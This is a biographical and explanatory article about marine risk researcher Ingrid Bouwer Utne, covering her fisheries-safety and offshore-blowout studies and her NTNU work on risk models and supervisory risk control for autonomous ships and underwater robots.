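# Ingrid Bouwer Utne: her career and her research on risk in ships and autonomous vessels

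## Who is Ingrid Bouwer Utne, and how did she become a professor of marine risk?

Ingrid Bouwer Utne is a professor at the Department of Marine Technology of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. She studies how accidents at sea happen and how to prevent them. Most of her recent work concerns autonomous vessels, which can sail for some or all of a voyage without a person at the controls. Her best-known contribution is supervisory risk control, in which the vessel carries an online risk model. A computer updates this model during the voyage with sensor readings and other data, and the control system uses it to choose the route, speed or operating mode. A grant from the European Research Council funds her work on the subject from 2025 to 2029.

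In her *Curriculum Vitae* of October 2024, Utne reports more than 180 scientific articles and an h-index of 45, meaning that 45 of her publications had at least 45 citations each. Besides ships, she has written about fish farms, drilling blowouts, offshore wind turbines and the electricity supply. She is also co-author, with Marvin Rausand, of a Norwegian textbook on risk analysis, published in 2009 and again in 2022. She came to marine technology indirectly, after training in other fields.

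### Navy, design and a doctorate

Between 1995 and 1997 Utne attended the Norwegian Navy's Officer Candidate School in Horten and served as an operations officer on two frigates, KNM Narvik and KNM Stavanger. She signed a contract with NATO's Immediate Reaction Force and spent three months with Standing Naval Force Atlantic, a multinational squadron of warships. After the navy she took basic courses in psychology and philosophy at NTNU from 1997 to 1999. She completed a master's degree in product design engineering in 2004. The product she developed for her thesis won an award in Venture Cup, a competition for business ideas, and the thesis won a prize as the one best suited to industrial use.

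She returned to ships through fisheries research. In 2004 she joined SINTEF Fisheries and Aquaculture, a research institute that is now part of SINTEF Ocean, as a research fellow and doctoral student. NTNU awarded her a doctorate in safety, reliability and maintenance in 2007. She took the degree in the Department of Production and Quality Engineering, though she now works in the Department of Marine Technology. Her NTNU staff page lists her thesis as *Sustainable Fishing Fleet; a Systems Engineering Approach*.

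### What she found in the cod fleet

The thesis dealt with overcapacity, which occurs when a fishing fleet's boats and gear can catch more fish than the stocks can sustain. The boats then put more pressure on the stocks, earn less, and burn a lot of fuel for what they land. Norwegian fisheries managers took most of their advice from biologists, who estimated the stocks, and economists, who worked out what was profitable. Utne thought engineers could contribute too, because better vessels and gear let the same number of boats catch more fish.

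Utne proposed a way for fisheries managers to reach decisions, rather than a reorganisation of fisheries management. She borrowed the procedure from systems engineering, the discipline of designing large, complex systems as a whole. The engineer first finds out what the people with a stake in the system need, then turns those needs into measurable requirements and compares alternatives and their trade-offs. Design, verification and testing follow. Utne (2006), in *Systems engineering principles in fisheries management*, argued that this procedure could combine knowledge scattered across several disciplines in one decision, and that it would make decisions more transparent and less risky. SINTEF Fisheries and Aquaculture had a similar ambition, according to the Research Council of Norway's description of a programme to develop the institute.

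To apply the procedure she first had to say what "sustainable" meant for a fleet. She settled on seven attributes, which Utne (2008), in *Acceptable sustainability in the fishing fleet*, lists:

- accident risk
- employment
- profitability
- quality of the fish meat
- catch capacity
- greenhouse gas emissions and acidification
- bycatch and selection, which concern how far a boat avoids catching fish it is not after

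Each attribute needed an indicator. For fuel use it was kilograms of fuel per kilogram of fish, and for accidents it was the fatal accident rate, which engineers usually state as deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. She included the fleet in the system but not the marine ecosystem, so she could use the evaluation to compare groups of vessels but not to establish whether the cod stock was healthy.

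In *System evaluation of sustainability in the Norwegian cod-fisheries*, Utne (2007) compared the ocean-going and coastal fleets and found "huge differences" between the vessel groups. The ocean-going fleet used more energy, while the coastal fleet had more deaths. The smallest vessels used the least fuel per kilogram of fish but had a very high accident risk. Which fleet was more sustainable therefore depended on the attributes considered.

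She then asked people with an interest in the fleet how much each attribute mattered to them. For the interviews she used the analytic hierarchy process, in which a person compares attributes two at a time and the analyst turns the answers into weights. The weights can change which fleet comes out ahead. In an invented example, the coastal fleet scores 9 out of 10 on energy and 3 on safety, and the ocean-going fleet scores 5 and 8. With a weight of 0.7 on energy and 0.3 on safety, the coastal fleet leads by 7.2 to 5.9. With the weights swapped, it trails by 4.8 to 7.1.

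Utne (2008) concluded in *Are the smallest fishing vessels the most sustainable?* that the smallest boats are less sustainable than people often claim if accident risk counts as the most important attribute. Someone who cares chiefly about emissions can accept all her measurements and still prefer the small boats. Utne acknowledged in her thesis that her tools rested on assumptions and value judgments and could not provide a correct answer on their own. She wanted managers to evaluate the fleet regularly with indicators. She thought a single sustainability index could be handy for this, but advised care with it, since an index simplifies and somebody has to choose the weights.

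In her thesis, she also compared cod fishing with cod farming, and she published on the subject with Dag Standal. She thought growth in farming might push Norway from quotas tied to individual vessels towards quotas that owners could trade.

Of the seven attributes, accident risk is the one that became her main subject.

### From SINTEF to a professorship

After her time at the fisheries institute, Utne worked as a research scientist at SINTEF Safety Research and as a postdoctoral fellow in NTNU's RAMS (reliability, availability, maintainability and safety) group. Her research moved away from fisheries for a while. With Per Hokstad and Jørn Vatn, she developed a way to model how critical infrastructures, such as the electricity supply, depend on one another, so that a failure in one can spread to another.

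In 2009 NTNU gave her a qualification fellowship in marine operation and maintenance, which led to a full professorship in July 2011, four years after her doctorate. She also worked part time as a researcher at the oil company Statoil, now Equinor, on production efficiency and on integrated operations, the industry's term for running offshore installations with close support from land. In 2010 she spent six months at the University of California, Berkeley.

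Utne headed the Marine Systems Research Group in 2012 and 2013 and was the department's deputy head for research from 2014 to July 2017. She sat on the board of the engineering faculty from 2013 to 2017 and on the university's research ethics committee from 2014 to 2018. She was also an affiliated researcher at NTNU AMOS, the university's centre for autonomous marine operations. In June 2020 the Norwegian government appointed her to a committee on the safety of cruise ships along the coast, and she served on it until 2022. She is a member of the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences.

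In 2021 she joined the NTNU Board, the university's highest governing body, as an employee representative. The board decides strategy and budget proposals and appoints the rector. Her 2024 CV lists the seat as current, but she appears to have left it since. NTNU dates that board's term from 1 August 2021 to 31 July 2025. Permanent academic staff elect three of the eleven members to four-year terms, according to NTNU's *Elections*, and Utne was not among the candidates NTNU (2025) presented for the next term.

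### What a risk analyst does

In Utne's field, risk has three parts: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. A risk analyst tries to work these out for a particular ship, platform or operation, ideally before an accident. The results help people such as ship owners and regulators decide whether the operation is safe enough and where to spend money on making it safer.

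An analyst studying the risks of a ferry that crosses a fjord begins by listing hazardous events. A hazardous event, such as a collision or a grounding, is the first event in a sequence that leads to harm if nobody controls it. Whether a collision kills anyone depends on the speed, where the other ship strikes, how fast water comes in and how well the crew evacuates the passengers. The analyst therefore works back from the hazardous event to its causes and forward to its consequences, and can look for safety measures on either side. For example, a better lookout makes a collision less likely, while more lifeboats can save lives after one.

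On both sides there are risk-influencing factors, which are conditions, such as traffic density and weather, that make a hazardous event more or less likely or severe. A factor need not cause an accident by itself; ferries cross safely in fog every winter. But fog combined with heavy traffic may be much worse than either alone, and a plain list of factors would not show that.

One way to handle such combinations is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities that the analyst can update as new information arrives. For the ferry, the diagram has three circles, labelled "fog", "heavy traffic" and "collision", with an arrow from each of the first two to the third. Each cause has a probability, and the collision has a probability for every combination of causes. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, there is fog on 10% of crossings and heavy traffic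 on 30%, and the two occur independently of each other.

| Fog | Heavy traffic | Share of all crossings | Collisions per 10,000 crossings of this kind | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63% | 1 | 0.63 |
| No | Yes | 27% | 4 | 1.08 |
| Yes | No | 7% | 6 | 0.42 |
| Yes | Yes | 3% | 30 | 0.90 |

The last column is the share of crossings multiplied by the collision rate. It sums to 3.03, so the analyst's estimate before knowing the day's conditions is about 3 collisions per 10,000 crossings.

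Now the captain reports fog, so the two rows without fog no longer apply. Traffic is still unknown, so the new estimate is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 30, or 13.2 per 10,000, more than four times the first figure. If the radar then shows heavy traffic, only the bottom row applies and the estimate rises to 30.

The same network also works backwards, from effect to cause. Suppose a collision has happened and an investigator does not yet know what the weather was. The two foggy rows contribute 0.42 + 0.90 = 1.32 of the total of 3.03, so the probability that there was fog is 1.32 / 3.03, or about 44%, up from 10% before the collision. This step uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, from which the network gets its name.

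The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers are hard to get. Serious accidents are rare, so many rows of a real table have few or no cases to count, and the analyst has to ask experts for their judgment. Each additional yes-or-no cause also doubles the number of rows, so an event with ten direct causes needs 1,024. The diagram's structure can be wrong too. If small boats stay in harbour when fog comes in, fog and traffic are not independent, so the diagram needs an arrow between them and the figures above no longer hold.

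Utne has applied such networks to practical problems since early in her professorship. In 2014, she and her doctoral student Juned Akhtar published one that models how crew fatigue affects the risk of a ship running aground.

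## How did she move from ship and offshore safety to autonomous vessels?

Utne moved gradually to studying autonomous vessels through work on underwater robots, while continuing her research on accidents. Her first paper on autonomy appeared in 2014, the same year as the fatigue study. By then she had studied fishing boats, merchant ships and drilling rigs, and she later reused several methods from that work.

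### Tired officers and small boats

In *Human fatigue's effect on the risk of maritime groundings*, Akhtar and Utne (2014) built a Bayesian belief network from 93 accident investigation reports. They based the network's numerical values on correlations among the fatigue-related factors in the reports. They adapted its structure from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the human causes of an accident into levels, from the person at the controls up to top management.

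In Akhtar and Utne's network, a fatigued operator makes a large ship on a long transit 23% more likely to run aground. They also compared watch systems. A pattern of eight- and four-hour watches (8–4–4–8) seemed to cause less fatigue than the two-watch system, in which the crew changes over every six or every twelve hours. But the watch system also affects how many people the ship carries, and once they took that into account, the two-watch system resulted in less fatigue and fewer groundings.

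All 93 reports concern accidents, so the 23% does not account for tired crews who reached port safely. A factor that correlates with fatigue in these reports also need not cause it.

In a follow-up, Akhtar and Utne (2015) found that tired crews run aground and collide in different ways. Groundings often happen in monotonous conditions, after the officer has overlooked the approaching seabed or fallen asleep. Collisions involve badly timed decisions, misconceptions and poor communication between the ships, and an alarm that wakes a sleeping officer would do little to prevent such misunderstandings.

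Utne had also returned to studying the fishing fleet, as her doctoral work had left her worried about its smallest boats. She co-wrote *Fatalities in the Norwegian fishing fleet 1990-2011* (McGuinness, Aasjord and colleagues, 2013). Edgar McGuinness, the lead author, continued the work in his doctoral thesis, *Safety in the Norwegian Fishing Fleet* (2016). He found that deaths and injuries had fallen significantly within a decade in every part of the fleet. Death rates were still consistently higher on the small coastal boats than on the larger vessels. Injury rates were higher on the larger vessels, though he thought many injuries on the smallest boats went unreported.

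Aasjord, a scientist at SINTEF, had earlier measured the difference. Between January 1998 and July 2006, boats under 13 metres had 24.8 fatal accidents per 10,000 man-years (a man-year is one person's full-time work for a year). That was 4.1 times the rate for vessels of 13 to 28 metres and 11.3 times the rate for the deep-sea fleet. At the rate for the smallest boats, someone who fished full time for 40 years would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying at work.

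McGuinness could identify the dangerous groups but not explain why they were dangerous, because the national accident records lacked detail and many entries were incomplete. He concluded that better accident reporting had the greatest potential to make fishing safer. The deaths have continued. In March 2024 Ingunn Marie Holmen, another author of the 2013 study, told SINTEF that a fisher who had fallen overboard while working alone on a small boat had just been added to the 155 lost since the turn of the millennium.

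Records were also scarce in fish farming. When Holen, Utne and colleagues (2017) studied deaths in Norwegian salmon and trout farming from 1982 to 2015, the only available source was a register that SINTEF Ocean keeps.

### Berkeley and the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, and the rig sank. Utne was at Berkeley that year and joined the Deepwater Horizon Study Group, which members of the university's Center for Catastrophic Risk Management had formed in May. Its 64 members worked without pay and answered to no other organisation. The group published its *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* in March 2011. Utne writes in her CV that the group advised the US presidential commission on the spill, the federal offshore regulator and the public.

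The group concluded that oil and gas had most probably entered the bottom of the well while the crew was preparing to leave it temporarily. Several tests did not reveal the leak, and the last defence, the blowout preventer on the seabed, also failed. The group thought the companies could have prevented the disaster by following existing guidelines and practices. It traced the causes to "gross imbalances" between production and protection, and judged that BP, which operated the well, had no functional safety culture.

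One of its observations, directly relevant to Utne's contribution, is that managers were meeting the crew on the rig to congratulate them on their safety record while the failures were developing. That record measured worker safety, which covers falls and other personal injuries, and a rig can do well on it while being close to a blowout.

Utne, Jon Espen Skogdalen and Jan Erik Vinnem wrote a working paper for the group on whether safety indicators could have given early warning. A safety indicator is a measure that a company or regulator tracks over time to judge how risky an operation is. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Drilling Risks* distinguishes major-accident indicators that count incidents and near misses from those that measure how well safety barriers perform.

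The three published their analysis as *Developing safety indicators for preventing offshore oil and gas deepwater drilling blowouts* (2011). They reviewed the indicators in the Risk Level Project, which monitors safety in Norway's oil and gas industry, to see how useful they were for deepwater drilling. Most of the major-hazard indicators concerned production installations, and only a few concerned mobile drilling rigs.

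They considered the number of kicks an important indicator for the whole drilling industry. A kick is an unwanted flow of fluid or gas into the well, and it can develop into a blowout if the crew does not control it. The Deepwater Horizon crew had in fact controlled a major one several weeks before the accident. But counting kicks was not enough, so Skogdalen, Utne and Vinnem proposed looking at other areas too, among them:

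- schedule and cost
- well planning
- how the operator responds to trouble in the well
- the condition of safety-critical equipment

They could suggest indicators for only some of these, and wrote that more research was needed to find indicators for the rest and test whether they were valid. That is a large reservation, because a project running behind schedule may be under dangerous pressure or may have stopped to fix something.

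The U.S. Chemical Safety Board raised a similar concern in 2012, warning that a focus on personal injuries and lost work time obscured the potential for catastrophic accidents (Insurance Journal, 2012). A BP spokesman said the company had developed more rigorous indicators since the blowout. Safety indicators were still among the key issues in the board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

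The study group also wanted operators, contractors and regulators to share real-time monitoring of wells, with decision support and alerts. Utne later worked on the same idea for ships. In 2015 she, Vinnem and Ingrid Schjølberg argued for online decision support to reduce the risk of collision when a shuttle tanker collects oil from a floating production vessel.

### Cruise ships in the north

In 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky almost ran aground in a storm at Hustadvika, on the Norwegian coast, with nearly 1,400 people on board. Utne and Vinnem responded with a series of newspaper articles. In *Dagens Næringsliv*, Norway's main business newspaper, they argued that the cruise industry could learn about safety from the offshore industry and from aviation. In other articles, they called the risk from cruise traffic in northern waters unacceptable and said it was time for regulation. In another,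 they asked whether Norway could rescue several thousand elderly tourists in high seas.

They based their argument on the consequences of an accident as much as its probability. A grounding may be unlikely on any one voyage, but a ship with thousands of passengers can overwhelm the rescue services in a remote area. Deciding how much of that risk is acceptable is also a political question, and Utne had taken a public position on it before she joined the government's cruise-safety committee in 2020. The committee examined cruise traffic in Norwegian waters for an Official Norwegian Report, an expert report that the government commissions before deciding on policy.

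She had written for newspapers before. In 2014 she, Schjølberg, Vinnem and Stein Haugen published an article in *Dagens Næringsliv* about tools against blowouts. During the pandemic she wrote about how much risk was acceptable in handling Covid-19.

### Starting under water

The first paper on autonomy in the publication list on Utne's NTNU page is a 2014 paper with Schjølberg about risk assessment for autonomous underwater vehicles in the Arctic. These vehicles have no pilot and no cable to a ship. Radio signals hardly travel through water and acoustic links carry little data, so operators cannot steer the vehicles directly, and the vehicles have to adapt to some extent by themselves. Under ice, they cannot simply surface when something goes wrong. Utne and Schjølberg identified hazards that came from the people and organisations running the vehicles, whereas earlier risk analyses had focused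 mostly on technical faults.

A year later, six of her 16 listed publications concerned autonomous or unmanned vehicles. Several dealt with robots that inspect, maintain and repair equipment on the seabed. Pilots usually steer these robots through a cable, and Utne and her colleagues studied how to make them more autonomous and whether existing standards would still apply. She also wrote with Schjølberg and Holmen about using autonomous systems to reduce the risk to fish-farm workers. A robot can take over the dangerous job of inspecting a net, but someone still has to launch and retrieve it.

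She kept working on her older subjects. In 2018 she published six papers on safety in fish farming and five on autonomous ships or underwater vehicles. In 2016 she and her colleagues also extended her work on safety indicators to autonomous subsea robots by developing indicators of collision risk.

In 2017 Utne wrote a paper with Asgeir Sørensen and Schjølberg on risk management for autonomous marine systems in general. Another paper from that year shows in more detail how she applied her earlier methods to the new field.

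### People working with machines

In *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation* (2017), Thieme and Utne started from the fact that people still plan an autonomous vehicle's mission, launch the vehicle, monitor it and may abort the mission. An error in the plan can cause a failure even if the vehicle works perfectly. Thieme and Utne therefore modelled the joint performance of the operators and the vehicle, again with a Bayesian belief network. Fatigue is one of the factors in the network, along with trust, workload, training, experience and reaction time.

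Utne had 93 accident reports for the fatigue study, but only a few investigations of lost vehicles for this one, far too few to fill in the network's tables. Asking experts for every number would have taken a lot of work, so Thieme and Utne adapted a shortcut that Vinnem and others had used for maintenance on offshore installations. The analyst draws up standard probability patterns for good and bad conditions, then gives each cause a weight.

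In a simplified, invented example, an operator has a 90% chance of performing well in good conditions and a 40% chance in bad conditions. Experience has a weight of 0.7 and fatigue 0.3. For an experienced but tired operator, the chance is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%, or 75%. For a rested beginner, it is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90%, or 55%. With ten yes-or-no causes, the analyst needs ten weights and the standard patterns instead of separate judgments for 1,024 rows.

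This saving can make the model less realistic. In this example, tiredness always lowers the chance of good performance by 15 percentage points, for beginners and experts alike, but in practice it may affect beginners much more. Thieme and Utne noted that human and organisational factors do not interact linearly, and they adapted the procedure for some parts of the network. They also had to leave out loops, which a Bayesian belief network cannot contain. Where two factors influenced each other, they kept the direction of influence that other researchers mentioned most often.

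Thieme and Utne tried the model on the operation of underwater vehicles at an NTNU robotics laboratory. Better-trained and more experienced operators helped most, along with more reliable autonomous functions in a vehicle with better situational awareness. These results are plausible, but the model rests largely on other people's research and on judgment, and they could make only limited comparisons with data. A laboratory could therefore use the results to decide what to examine first, but not to predict how many missions it would save.

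Moving from underwater vehicles to ships raised the question of whether existing ship risk models would work for autonomous ships. In 2018 Thieme, Utne and Haugen reviewed 64 of these models and found none directly suitable. Utne's own grounding model deals with fatigue among people on the bridge, but an autonomous ship may have nobody there. Its software can still fail, and a human supervisor ashore can get tired or misread the situation. To adapt the model, an analyst would have to add these causes and the connections between them, with hardly any accidents to learn from.

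### NTNU AMOS

Much of this work was connected to NTNU AMOS, a Norwegian centre of excellence that closed in 2023. Utne, an affiliated researcher, and Thieme both listed the centre as their affiliation on the 2017 paper. Her publication list also includes more work with control engineers from about this time, with Tor Arne Johansen of NTNU's cybernetics department as a co-author in 2015 and Sørensen in 2017.

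In Norwegian SciTech News' *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying* (2024), Utne said that being able to collaborate across disciplines at AMOS was very important for the development of her research. In her view, people who work on control systems and AI may struggle to see what a risk analyst can contribute, but people at AMOS understood it quickly. Her publications are consistent with this account, but they do not show whether she would have taken the same path without the centre.

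She also connected the new work with accidents on crewed ships. In November 2018 the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS near Bergen. The officer of the watch had not understood that the tanker was moving, even after its crew called him on the radio. Utne, who had served on frigates, thought better decision support could have made such a misunderstanding less likely. She added that AI and autonomous systems are not adequate safety measures on their own.

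In the article, she complained mainly that designers often spend a long time on control systems and algorithms and bring in risk analysis late. In her recent projects, the risk models came first and the control algorithms were built on them, an approach that led to supervisory risk control. "I am not aware of any others who are working in this way," she said. Other researchers had combined risk analysis with autonomy before. Thieme and Utne cited an earlier Bayesian belief network for managing the risk of underwater vehicles and a risk-based design process for autonomous ships. Her narrower claim is that risk analysts should help write the system that makes the decisions.

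## Which projects has she led, and who has she worked with?

Since 2018 Utne has managed four research projects on autonomous systems. She also leads the safety work at SFI AutoShip, a research centre for autonomous ships at NTNU. In most of these projects she has worked with control engineers.

| Project | Years | Funders | Subject | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNLOCK | 2018–2023 | Research Council of Norway | Underwater vehicles and drones | Project manager |
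| ORCAS | 2018–2024 | Research Council of Norway, Kongsberg Maritime, DNV | Autonomous ships | Project manager |
| SFI AutoShip | 2020–2028 | Research Council of Norway, industry | Autonomous ships | Leader of the safety and assurance work package |
| SAFEGUARD | 2024–2027 | Research Council of Norway, Equinor, Vår Energi | Robots that patrol infrastructure at sea | Project manager |
| BREACH | 2025–2029 | European Research Council | Risk information for autonomous systems and their human supervisors | Principal investigator |

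The years in this section come from Utne's CV or her NTNU staff page. The university's project pages give some different dates, with SAFEGUARD starting in September 2023 and BREACH in December 2025.

### Drones, ships and pipelines

Utne, Tor Arne Johansen and Asgeir Sørensen were the principal scientists on UNLOCK, a fundamental research project, according to NTNU's *UNLOCK*. They wanted to build online risk modelling, testing and verification into the control system, and thought that highly intelligent systems that learn could not be approved without this. Their test cases were underwater vehicles that map the ocean and drones that inspect industrial structures, but they expected the results to apply far more widely.

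ORCAS dealt with ships. Its two industrial partners were Kongsberg Maritime, which makes control systems for ships, and DNV, which sets technical standards for ships and certifies them. A ship without a crew has nobody on board to repair an engine. NTNU's *ORCAS* rules out shutting the ship down every time its autonomous systems create a hazard, because of the cost and the risk. The researchers therefore wanted navigation, power and propulsion systems that could detect problems early and deal with them.

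ORCAS had three doctoral students, each with a different main supervisor. Utne supervised Thomas Johansen on risk-based control, Sørensen supervised Tobias Torben on verification, and Tor Arne Johansen supervised Simon Blindheim on decision-making. All six co-wrote *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (2023).

NTNU's *Safety & Assurance* lists four tasks for Utne's work package at SFI AutoShip: managing risk in operation, safe design, verification and simulation, and legal issues, including liability. One doctoral student there, Ayoub Tailoussane, is studying how the international rules for preventing collisions apply to autonomous vessels.

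NTNU cited the damage to the Nord Stream and Balticconnector gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea when it launched SAFEGUARD. The aim is to have robots patrol pipelines and other installations for long periods, and some might stay on the seabed between inspections. The energy companies Equinor and Vår Energi help fund the project, and NTNU's *SAFEGUARD* also lists the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment as a partner. A robot that stays out for weeks will often be far from help, so it needs to decide on its own whether to continue or turn back.

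### BREACH

In 2024 the European Research Council awarded Utne an Advanced Grant of NOK 29 million, about $2.6 million, for BREACH. The council gives these grants to researchers with more than ten years of outstanding work. The grant funds four doctoral and two postdoctoral posts over five years, according to *NOK 29 million to make robots smarter* in Norwegian SciTech News.

BREACH's main addition to the earlier projects is an attempt to share risk information between the machine and its human supervisor. Utne told Norwegian SciTech News that robots should assess risk, and that operators should be able to see these assessments "so they know what the robots are 'thinking'".

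Suppose an autonomous vessel suddenly turns towards the shore. A supervisor who sees only the new course may think something has failed and take over. If the screen also shows that the probability of a collision ahead has risen and the water near the shore is deep enough, the supervisor can judge whether the turn makes sense. The supervisor can also use the screen to spot mistakes, such as when the vessel has missed a small boat that is visible on camera.

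Utne and her colleagues had considered the supervisor before this project. ORCAS aimed partly to give both the ship and its operator a better picture of the situation, and in 2024 Thomas Johansen and Utne published a paper on how people and autonomous ships can collaborate in supervisory risk control. But these were separate pieces of work. In this project's objective, published by the European Union's research database CORDIS in *A human-like perception system for marine applications*, Utne wrote that there was no fundamental framework for supporting both the autonomous system and its supervisors. She plans to build one from quantitative risk models, data and simulation, covering hardware, software, people and the environment. The project will also include demonstrations in which several autonomous vehicles plan and carry out missions.

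Two of the four doctoral students work mainly on the human side. Abubakar Badawi is modelling the risks that arise when people and autonomous systems interact, and Nurul Fatimah is studying how to monitor and display risk. The other two work on supervisory risk control, and one of them also works on verifying it.

By late 2026, the project had helped fund two path planners, programs that choose a vessel's route. In *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026) described a planner with an adjustable balance between a short route and a low probability of collision or grounding. They ran it 50 times at each setting in a simulation with fixed and moving obstacles.

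| Weight on distance | Mean path length | Mean hazard probability | Highest hazard probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 0.154 | 0.51 |

Lowering the weight on distance from 0.9 to 0.3 reduced the mean probability by about 73% and made the path only 8% longer. But the highest probability hardly changed, so the planner still sometimes chose a very risky route. Only the lowest weight in the table avoided this, with paths 30% longer than at 0.9.

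The second planner, from Gezer, Kaya and colleagues' *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), addresses this problem by rejecting any stretch of route where a risk score exceeds 0.15 at a point it checks, however low the average is. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the probability and severity of collisions and groundings. The researchers tested the planner in a simulated entry to the harbour at Kristiansund, a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, fast enough for the planner to produce a new route roughly every 17 seconds as another vessel moved.

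This planner also stores the probabilities behind each score, so a person can open the resulting map and see whether collision or grounding makes a given place dangerous. Utne wants supervisors to have this kind of information. Gezer and colleagues tested the planner but not how people would use the map, so whether it helps supervisors is still unknown.

They also list several limits of the planner itself. They set the weights in the risk model themselves and did not calibrate it to accident data, so its probabilities can be used to rank places by risk but not to predict how often accidents will happen there. The planner assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed. It also does not account for the international collision rules, so it may pass another ship on the forbidden side if the risk there looks low. The other ship's captain might not expect that, which would create a risk.

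BREACH funded Utne and Ozan Kaya's work on these planners. Kaya was then a postdoctoral fellow in her group and is now at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. Emir Cem Gezer, a doctoral student at SFI AutoShip, and Roger Skjetne, an NTNU colleague of Utne's, had other funding for the second paper.

### Her doctoral students

In November 2026 NTNU listed 17 doctoral graduates with Utne as main supervisor and nine more she had co-supervised. Their thesis titles show how her research changed. The five from 2013 to 2017 concern ageing oil and gas equipment, offshore wind farms, fatigue at sea, safety in fishing, and collisions between passing ships and offshore installations, and none mentions autonomy.

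Seven of the twelve since 2018 have "autonomous" in the title. Two of the other five are about fish farming. Another, by Anna Sophia Hüllein, assesses the sustainability of power systems on a coastal fishing vessel, which is close to the subject of Utne's own doctorate.

Christoph Thieme, Børge Rokseth and Jeevith Hegde all finished in 2018 and stayed on as postdoctoral fellows. After his work on human operators, Thieme turned to software, which is difficult to fit into a traditional risk analysis. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail at a given age because it wears out, but software does not age. Its faults are present from the start or introduced by an update, according to the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Risk Assessment of Autonomous System Control Software*. In 2020 Thieme, Utne, Hegde and Ali Mosleh published a two-part method for classifying software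 failures and including them in a risk model. Thieme has since moved to SINTEF Digital.

Rokseth worked with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method in which analysts look for ways that control of a system could be inadequate, as well as parts that could fail. He, Utne and Jan Erik Vinnem used it to work out what engineers should test on advanced ships. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (2020), which he wrote with Utne, Sørensen and Vinnem, outlines a framework for online risk models. He is now an associate professor in NTNU's cybernetics department and co-supervises two of Utne's current doctoral students.

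Hegde studied robots that inspect and repair equipment on the seabed. With Utne and others, he developed traffic rules for robots working in the same area and safety envelopes, which are zones around a robot that help it keep a safe distance from other objects.

The next group worked on how a vessel can use risk information to make decisions. Thomas Johansen, who graduated in 2024, developed risk-based control for autonomous ships. Renan Guedes Maidana graduated the same year. His work included a path planner that used the probabilities of collision and grounding. Kaya and colleagues later took their Bayesian belief network from a 2023 paper that Maidana wrote with Utne, Sørensen and Susanna Dybwad Kristensen.

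Kristensen received her doctorate in 2026 for work at SFI AutoShip. She studied which risk metric a vessel's control system should use to compare actions. In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) examined whether the choice of metric changes what a vessel does.

### Her main co-authors

Sørensen and Tor Arne Johansen contributed control engineering. A person can use a long risk report, but a control system needs an output that bears directly on its next decision and arrives in time, and control engineers know what form that output must take. Sørensen and Johansen also supervised several doctoral students, including Torben and Blindheim, with Utne as co-supervisor.

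Vinnem and Marvin Rausand came from risk analysis. Rausand worked with Utne on reliability, product safety and maintenance, as well as on their textbook. Vinnem, now an emeritus professor, brought long experience of the offshore industry. NTNU's *The Marine Technology Risk, Safety and Asset Management Group* also describes a project by the university's risk group on ships that hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters. The researchers wanted to give the operators at the controls early warnings and a real-time picture of the risk. This work on supporting human decisions came before Utne began to focus on machines that make decisions themselves.

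Ingrid Schjølberg had expertise in underwater robots, the first autonomous vehicles Utne studied. Schjølberg co-supervised Thieme and Hegde. She was also the main supervisor for two students who developed underwater robots for fish farms, and Utne was their co-supervisor.

Mosleh and Marilia Ramos, both at the University of California, Los Angeles, work on probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers have long used this family of methods to estimate how likely different accident sequences are at nuclear and chemical plants. Ramos was one of Utne's postdoctoral fellows from 2017 to 2019. With Utne and Mosleh, she analysed what operators must do to help an autonomous ship avoid a collision, and how they could fail.

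### Textbooks and workshops

Besides the Norwegian textbook with Rausand, Utne has worked on two books in English. In 2012 she, Per Hokstad and Jørn Vatn edited a guide, later published in Chinese, to analysing how infrastructures depend on one another. In 2022 she, Vinnem and her former postdoctoral fellow Tarannom Parhizkar published *Online Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Complex Marine Systems*, written for operators and students.

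Utne also co-organises the International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety, which NTNU and UCLA started in Trondheim in 2019. The University of Stuttgart later joined them, and the sixth workshop took place in 2025. The organisers invite researchers, regulators and companies that work on cars, ships, robots and other machines, because many of these machines' safety problems are similar.

At the 2022 meeting, for example, participants discussed driverless taxis in San Francisco. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) report in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that more than half a dozen of the taxis stopped in a street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. They concluded that stopping is not always the safest response to a failure. The same applies at sea, where a ship that stops its engines can drift aground.

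At the 2024 workshop in Krakow, 30 people from 23 organisations asked whether autonomous systems had met the expectations of five years earlier. Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* that robots had spread quickly in warehouses, where the tasks are well defined. Road transport and shipping had fallen behind, with some exceptions, mainly because of regulation and the difficulty of operating in open surroundings.

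Participants also discussed the people who supervise these systems. As automation takes over routine work, supervisors get less practice and may trust the system too much, yet they still have to intervene when something goes wrong. The group recommended clearer displays and systems that can explain their decisions. Several participants thought existing methods for assessing human error needed to change to suit autonomous operations.

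They could not settle how safe an autonomous system should be. The public often expects it to be safer than a system with a human operator, and Morozov and colleagues ask whether public opinion, experts, politicians or the people who deal with the system directly should decide what risk is acceptable. These are the views of a small, invited group, not measurements of the systems' safety. But someone designing a planner like the one for Kristiansund still has to set a numerical level of acceptable risk.

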